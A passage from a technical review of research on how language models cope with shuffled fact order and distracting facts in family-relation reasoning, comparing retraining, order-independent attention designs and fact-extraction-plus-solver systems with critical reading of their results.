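Here hₜ,ₚ is the average state over all prompt tokens for problem t in order p, with T = 100 problems and P = 50 orders. The vector μₚ is the centre of the states for order p, and μ is the average of these centres. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The numerator measures the spread between orders, and the denominator measures the spread between problems within the same order.

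For example, suppose that each state is a single number and that two problems give 1 and 3 in order A but 7 and 9 in order B. The centres of the two orders are 2 and 8, so the spread between orders is 9, the spread within them is 1 and the ratio is 9. If order B gave 2 and 4 instead, the ratio would be 0.25. A model whose states were identical in every order would have a ratio of 0.

Tao found that the most accurate models had high ratios, even though the order is irrelevant to the answer. The table shows the rank correlations between accuracy and the ratio, averaged over layers.

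| Needed rules | Distractor chains | Correlation | After controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.47 (p = 0.078) |

When problems need three rules, the result is inconclusive after controlling for size, possibly because most models did badly on this version, which makes their ranking less reliable.

The correlations don't show that representing order helps a model reason. Several of the models are related to one another, and some specialise in mathematics or code, which could affect both measures. The ratio can also rise because a model's states differ less between problems, even if the separation between orders stays the same. Tao also notes that the ratio may capture superficial information about position instead of how the rules depend on one another. Accuracy is an average over all 50 orders, so the study doesn't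 measure how often changing the order changed a model's answer.

### Following a chain past distracting facts

The experiments on addresses ask for one stated fact, but family stories require combining several. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied chains of two facts, some of them about families. For example:

- John is the father of Paul. Paul is the father of Mark.
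- Sam is the father of Tom. Tom is the father of Luke.

The prompt mixes these statements and ends with "Therefore, John is the grandfather of". The correct next word is "Mark". The second chain is a distractor, like disconnected noise in CLUTRR.

Adding one such chain roughly halved the probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the correct answer. On average, the model gave about the same probability to the end of each chain, so Guo and colleagues conclude that it guesses between them at random. But if the order of the chains is random, a model that always chose the first chain would produce the same averages. To support random guessing, the two probabilities would have to be similar within individual prompts.

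To see how a model could learn to do better, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial version of the task. It first learned to guess among the ends of the chains. It could exclude people like Paul, who appear as both child and father, because the contributions from these two appearances cancelled out. After around 800 training steps, its performance suddenly improved as it learned a method that they call a sequential query. In terms of the family example, the layers work as follows:

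1. The first layer copies each father's name into the state of his child. Paul's state now contains "John", and Mark's contains "Paul".
2. In the second layer, the last token searches for a state that contains "John". It finds Paul's and copies "Paul" into its own state.
3. In the third layer, the last token searches for a state that contains "Paul" and finds Mark's, which gives the answer.

Sam, Tom and Luke never match either search, so adding more unrelated chains does little harm. The evidence for this mechanism is good. The small network's attention patterns show each step, and a simplified model with three adjustable numbers, one for each step, reproduced the sudden improvement.

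Guo and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 could learn the same method quickly. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distracting chain. Afterwards it gave a high probability to the correct answer even when the prompt contained five chains, so it had evidently learned more than how to skip one extra chain. But its answers don't show that it learned the predicted method, because other methods of following names could generalise equally well. The added chains were all of the same kind, so the result also doesn't show that the model would answer correctly if a distractor were attached to the relevant chain, such as a second child of Paul's.

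With one distracting chain, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but when there were several, they favoured the correct answer more, without any fine-tuning. All these tests measured the model's next word, so they don't show how well a model does when it can write out the intermediate step.

The method a model learns could also determine whether the order of the facts matters. Earlier theoretical work proposed an alternative to the sequential query, in which the model traces a chain backwards from each possible answer. Mark's state would first collect "Paul" and then "John", and the last token would search for the state containing "John". With a causal mask, this works only if the statement about John and Paul comes before the one about Paul and Mark. The sequential query works in either order because both of its searches start from the last token, which can use every earlier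 statement.

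## Retraining and redesigning language models against order and distractors

When Li and Minervini trained an LSTM on noisy family stories, it learned to handle the noise but got much worse at clean stories. A remedy for language models could fail in the same way. It should improve accuracy even with orders or distractors that the model hasn't seen, without reducing accuracy on ordinary problems. Researchers have tried changing the training data, removing information about order from the transformer, and extracting the facts from the text before reasoning.

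### Shuffling the training data

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, took about 1,000 training problems from each of three logic datasets: FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. For each problem, they added a copy with the same answer but with the premises in random order. They then fine-tuned three models and tested them on new problems, in the original order and in random orders. These are the averages over the three datasets:

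| Model | Training data | Original order | Random order | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original only | 62.9% | 61.8% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | With shuffled copies | 70.7% | 69.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original only | 54.9% | 52.9% | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | With shuffled copies | 63.1% | 62.6% | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Original only | 44.2% | 44.5% | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | With shuffled copies | 58.7% | 58.4% | 0.3 |

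The shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points on both shuffled and unshuffled problems. But the difference in accuracy between the two orders was small to begin with, and it shrank clearly only for Llama 2, so average accuracy doesn't show that the models became consistently less sensitive to order.

The shuffled copies also doubled the amount of training data. To check whether this explained the gain, He and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of training steps, and the models trained with shuffled copies still did better. But a model trained for the same number of steps on only the original data sees each text twice as often. Shuffling may help by making the texts harder to memorise rather than by teaching the model that order is irrelevant. Training on copies that reword the premises but keep their order would help to separate these explanations.

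Mistral's gains of about 18 points on RuleTaker and LogicNLI call for particular caution because they are measured against training that had failed. After ordinary fine-tuning, Mistral scored 52.9% on RuleTaker, which has two possible answers, and 25.2% on LogicNLI, which has four. Both scores are close to guessing.

He and colleagues also tried copies whose order was closer to or further from the original, as measured by Kendall's τ. On RuleTaker, Llama 3 scored 80.6% after training on copies with τ around −0.6, but 64.3% with τ around −0.2 and 74.8% with τ around 0. These jumps have no obvious cause, so training results probably vary a lot by chance. Fully random copies did best in five of the six comparisons, which is some evidence for using varied orders. More copies helped up to a point. In one test, accuracy rose from 77.3% with one copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to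 77.7% with five.

### Reordering the steps of a proof

The steps of a solution can also come in different orders, but some steps depend on others. For example:

1. Donald's father is Michael and Michael's sister is Dorothy, so Dorothy is Donald's aunt.
2. Dorothy's son is Paul and Paul's son is Tim, so Tim is Dorothy's grandson.
3. Tim is therefore the grandson of Donald's aunt.

Steps 1 and 2 can change places, but step 3 has to come last. Only two of the 3! = 6 possible orders are valid, which gives a "topological freedom index" of 2/6, or 0.33.

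The datasets contain answers but no written solutions, so He et al. had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each problem from the premises and the correct answer, then list the premises and earlier steps that each step uses. A program turned these lists into a dependency graph and generated orders consistent with it.

Adding one reordered solution per problem to the training data, where a valid reordering existed, raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points over training on the solutions in their original order. When the researchers instead shuffled the steps without regard to their dependencies, accuracy was lower in 15 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 7.6 points, for Llama 3 on FOLIO problems with shuffled premises. This fits the structure of FOLIO, where half of the solutions allow less than a tenth of the possible step orders.

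Shuffling both the premises and the steps was also worse than reordering the steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. He and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to learn two kinds of equivalence at once. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly, but they suggest that more shuffling isn't always better.

Random shuffles may also miss the orders that a model handles worst. *PEARL* (2025) trains a second network to propose difficult orders, while the language model learns to do well on them. This training made models more resistant to harmful orders and improved their average performance. The paper mainly studies the order of worked examples in a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about the order of facts.

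### Training on distractors

To train models on distractors, Yang and colleagues built GSM-DC, a set of arithmetic problems generated from dependency graphs. Each node in a graph is a quantity, and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends on it. A program first finds the chain of calculations that leads to the answer. It then turns unused nodes into distractors, which can depend on the needed quantities but can't affect them.

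In one problem, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. Science Park has 4 Zion Markets, so Arts Campus has 16 Meat Markets. The benchmark records this answer as 1 because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5. One distractor gives the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three needed quantities. Like the fact about Dorothy's son, it is connected to the chain but isn't needed to find the answer.

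The main score counts a solution only if every step is correct and none is unneeded. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues report that the error rate grows roughly as

E ∝ m^δ

where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they estimate δ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value is hard to reconcile with the scores. It implies that fifteen distractors should cause almost four times as many errors as one, but the error rate rose only from 57% to 81%. The scores do support the simpler conclusion that more distractors do more harm.

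For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in training and tested each version on problems with and without distractors:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
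| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Moderate number | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Training on many distractors gave the best results. On problems of up to 15 steps, it reduced the difference in scores between clean problems and those with distractors from 46 points to 4, without lowering scores on the clean ones. Even on problems with few distractors, the model trained on many scored 78.4%, compared with 67.2% for the model trained on few.

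Training on few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by 15 points, much as noise training had harmed the LSTM. This is surprising because the "few" category can include problems with no distractors, so it should be the closest to clean training. An unlucky training run could explain the drop, since the results cover only one small model.

The evidence for wider generalisation is weak. Every distractor came from the same generator, so the tests don't show how the model would handle a new kind, such as the remark about the smaller kiwis. The gain also faded quickly on longer problems. At 16 steps, the model trained on mixed distractors scored 33.3%, compared with 22.0% for the one trained on clean problems. At 17 steps, they scored 20.7% and 21.0%. Because the generator limits the size of each graph, longer problems leave less room for distractors, so the tests beyond 15 steps are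 better evidence about length than about distraction.

Yang and colleagues improved results on long problems by adding a search guided by a process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions. The language model proposes several next steps, and the search keeps those with the highest scores. For the model trained on many distractors, this raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% on problems with 16 to 22 steps, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on shorter ones. The researchers see this as a sign that reinforcement learning could make models more robust. But their search uses the scores only to choose between steps, not to change the language model itself as reinforcement learning would.

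### Removing information about order

Training can make a model less sensitive to order, but it can't guarantee the same answer every time. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, get a guarantee by changing how a transformer processes its input. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, needs no new training. Someone marks the parts of the prompt whose order shouldn't matter, and the method then changes their position numbers and the attention mask. If each word counts as one token, the opening family story looks like this:

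| Text | Ordinary positions | Set-Based Prompting | Earlier text it can use under Set-Based Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Facts:" | 1 | 1 | None |
| "Donald's father is Michael" | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Facts:" |
| "Michael's sister is Dorothy" | 6–9 | 2–5 | "Facts:" |
| The question | From 10 | From 6 | Everything before it |

The proof rests on the fact that attention is a weighted sum. In simplified form, the output for token i is

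output(i) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ W(xⱼ + pᵢⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the state of token j, pᵢⱼ is its position, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W is a matrix of learned weights. The mask Mᵢⱼ is 1 if token i can use token j and 0 if it can't. As in a graph model, the sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so order can affect the output only through the positions and the mask. Set-Based Prompting keeps both the same however the facts are listed, so the output doesn't change, whatever the model's weights.

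The drawback of this guarantee is that the model can no longer use the other facts when it processes the words of one fact. Dorothy's state can't include that she is the sister of Donald's father, even when the fact about Donald comes first. The model has to combine the two facts later, while it processes the question or writes its answer. The sequential query that Guo and colleagues found in their small transformer should still be possible, since it only moves information within each fact and then searches from the last token.

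McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as the unordered parts. For most models, accuracy stayed within the range that ordinary prompting gave for two orders of the options. Llama 3 models did less well, and on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, their accuracy with the method was about as low as with the worst of the 24 possible orders.

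In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions from 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The unmodified model was right 50% to 56% of the time. With Set-Based Prompting, it scored 42.5% with 10 documents, 26.3% with 20 and 14.1% with 30. As the method guarantees, these scores did not depend on where the needed document appeared, but they fell steeply as the number of documents grew. The method may also lose accuracy on relational input, which can contain many facts.

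### Sorting the facts first

A simpler way to get the same answer for every order is to have a short program sort the facts before the model reads them. The limit on sorting that Alur and colleagues proved doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the transformer itself. If the program sorts the facts alphabetically, for instance, the model receives the same text whatever their original order, though alphabetical order may be unhelpful for solving the problem.

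Yoon and colleagues' method, RoToR, sorts the facts and changes the positions assigned to them. It treats each fact in turn as the last on the list, so that the model can use all the others when processing it. If the sorted facts are A, B and C, the model processes the words in B as if the order were C, A, B. Like Set-Based Prompting, RoToR needs no new training.

One test of RoToR used knowledge-graph triples, which resemble the facts in a linearised family story. With 30 triples, shuffling lowered the unmodified Llama model's accuracy from 50.2% to 49.5%, while RoToR scored 53.1% before shuffling and 52.8% after. The unmodified model lost less than one point, so order sensitivity can explain only a small part of RoToR's three-point advantage.

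On MMLU, RoToR lowered accuracy in the original order from 68.3% to 63.2%. Yoon and colleagues recovered the loss by running both versions of the model and generally using the more confident answer, while favoring the unmodified version. The combination scored 68.5%, but its accuracy fell to 65.1% when they reversed the options, almost as large a drop as the unmodified model's, from 68.3% to 64.8%. The combination therefore lost most of RoToR's protection against reordering.

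### Training order-independent models

Pretrained models have never seen several pieces of text with the same position numbers, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tested this by training Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the format of Set-Based Prompting. The usual training loss made accuracy worse. They got better results with a loss that compares the correct option with the strongest wrong one:

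L = max(0, m − (p − n))

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n is the highest such value among the wrong answers, and m is the margin by which p should exceed n. After this training, the model did better on CommonsenseQA, which it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was higher than the share of questions that the original model answered correctly in at least one of two ordinary orders.

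Some of this gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. A model trained on the ordinary format improved less, but it was tested with Set-Based Prompting, which put it at a disadvantage. Retraining barely changed the model's general language ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 12.66 to 12.76.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives stronger evidence that training can remove the loss in accuracy. Its model also gives all the unordered parts the same starting position and blocks attention between them. Blocking attention is necessary because the model can mix up facts if it relies on equal positions alone. For example, if a story states that Donald's father is Michael and Helen's father is George, both fathers' names have the same position. Without the block, the model couldn't distinguish this story from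 one in which the fathers were swapped.

On science questions from ARC-Challenge, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% over all orders of the options, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures. Egressy and Stühmer gave both designs some additional pretraining and compared them across five base models and four datasets. Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary version in 18 of the 20 comparisons and higher worst-order accuracy in all 20. It also did best in 10 of 12 tests on datasets it hadn't trained on. Testing required 32-bit arithmetic, because less precise calculations round differently when the order changes.

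These results show that order independence needn't lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Family stories are harder because the model has to combine facts instead of choosing between options. Stories in English are harder still, because a sentence such as "His sister is Dorothy" taken alone doesn't show who "his" refers to. Testing Set-LLM on CLUTRR triples would avoid the pronouns and show whether the model can combine facts that it processes separately.

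### Extracting the facts first

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* uses GPT-3 to extract facts from the text, including each person's gender, and leaves the reasoning to a logic solver with hand-written kinship rules. GPT-3 learns how to write the facts from a few examples in the prompt. The solver treats the facts as an unordered collection, so their order in the text can change the answer only if it changes what GPT-3 extracts.

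The system did well on noisy stories without training on them. On CLUTRR's original test files for noise-trained models, it scored 83% with supporting noise, 75% with irrelevant noise and 67% with disconnected noise. The best of four neural models trained on the matching kind of noise scored 68%, 63% and 57%.

On the corrected version of CLUTRR, faulty data accounted for 16 of the system's 37 mistakes. The other 21 occurred because GPT-3 parsed the story incorrectly. In one story, Watt and Celestine ask their mother if they can play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded a mother-child relation between Watt and Celestine. The solver can't detect this kind of error. Without the 16 faulty stories, the system's accuracy was 94.5%.

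The choice of language model matters a great deal, even when the solver and its rules stay the same. On one-step StepGame problems with noise, a small version of GPT-3 gave the system an accuracy of 45%, while a larger version gave 93%. Long chains are also more vulnerable to misreading. If the model extracts each needed fact correctly with probability q, and mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole chain survives is

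P(chain correct) = qᵏ

With q = 0.95, this is 90% for two facts but only 60% for ten.

### Path-of-Thoughts

Path-of-Thoughts, a system by Zhang and colleagues, adds a path-finding step between extraction and reasoning. A language model turns the story and the question into a graph. An ordinary search algorithm then finds every path between the two people in the question, and a language model or a logic solver works out the relation along each path separately. Choosing paths removes the facts that are not on them and puts the rest in chain order, so it could help with both distractors and order.

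The path step helped much more when GPT-4o did the reasoning than when a logic solver did. On noise-free CLUTRR stories, the step raised the system's score from 50.7% to 61.9% with GPT-4o, but only from 67.2% to 67.7% with the solver. The small gain with the solver is expected, since a solver can find the needed facts on its own.

The solver needs help when the extracted facts contradict each other, because a contradiction anywhere in the story can prevent it from answering. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding seven kinds of error to graphs from CLUTRR, such as reversed relations and false extra facts. The solver with the path step did at least as well as the solver alone on every kind of error, and it stayed accurate as the number of errors increased.

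This test always left the needed chain intact, so it doesn't cover the most damaging extraction mistakes. If the language model misses that Dorothy is Michael's sister, there may be no path from Donald to Dorothy. In the experiment with GPT-4o on real stories, 39 of 1,048 produced no path, and the system got all 39 wrong.

The table compares Path-of-Thoughts with the earlier solver system, using newer language models in place of GPT-3. All scores are for noise-free CLUTRR stories.

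| Language model | Step-by-step prompt | Earlier solver system | Path-of-Thoughts, language model reasons | Path-of-Thoughts, solver reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| o1-mini | 61.0% | 20.2% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.2% | 2.3% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 70.2% | 44.0% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

The earlier system's score of 2.3% with GPT-5 probably reflects a failure of extraction, not logic. Path-of-Thoughts uses the same kinship rules and scored 65.4% with the same model, and the path step had made almost no difference to the solver with GPT-4o. The extraction prompts are the most likely cause, so such a system may need new prompts whenever the language model changes.

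With reasoning effort raised to medium, GPT-5 no longer needed the extra structure on these stories. It scored 73.2% from the story and question alone, slightly more than either version of Path-of-Thoughts. Any remaining advantage of extracting the facts first was too small to appear in the scores, though errors in CLUTRR's labels may hide small differences at this level.
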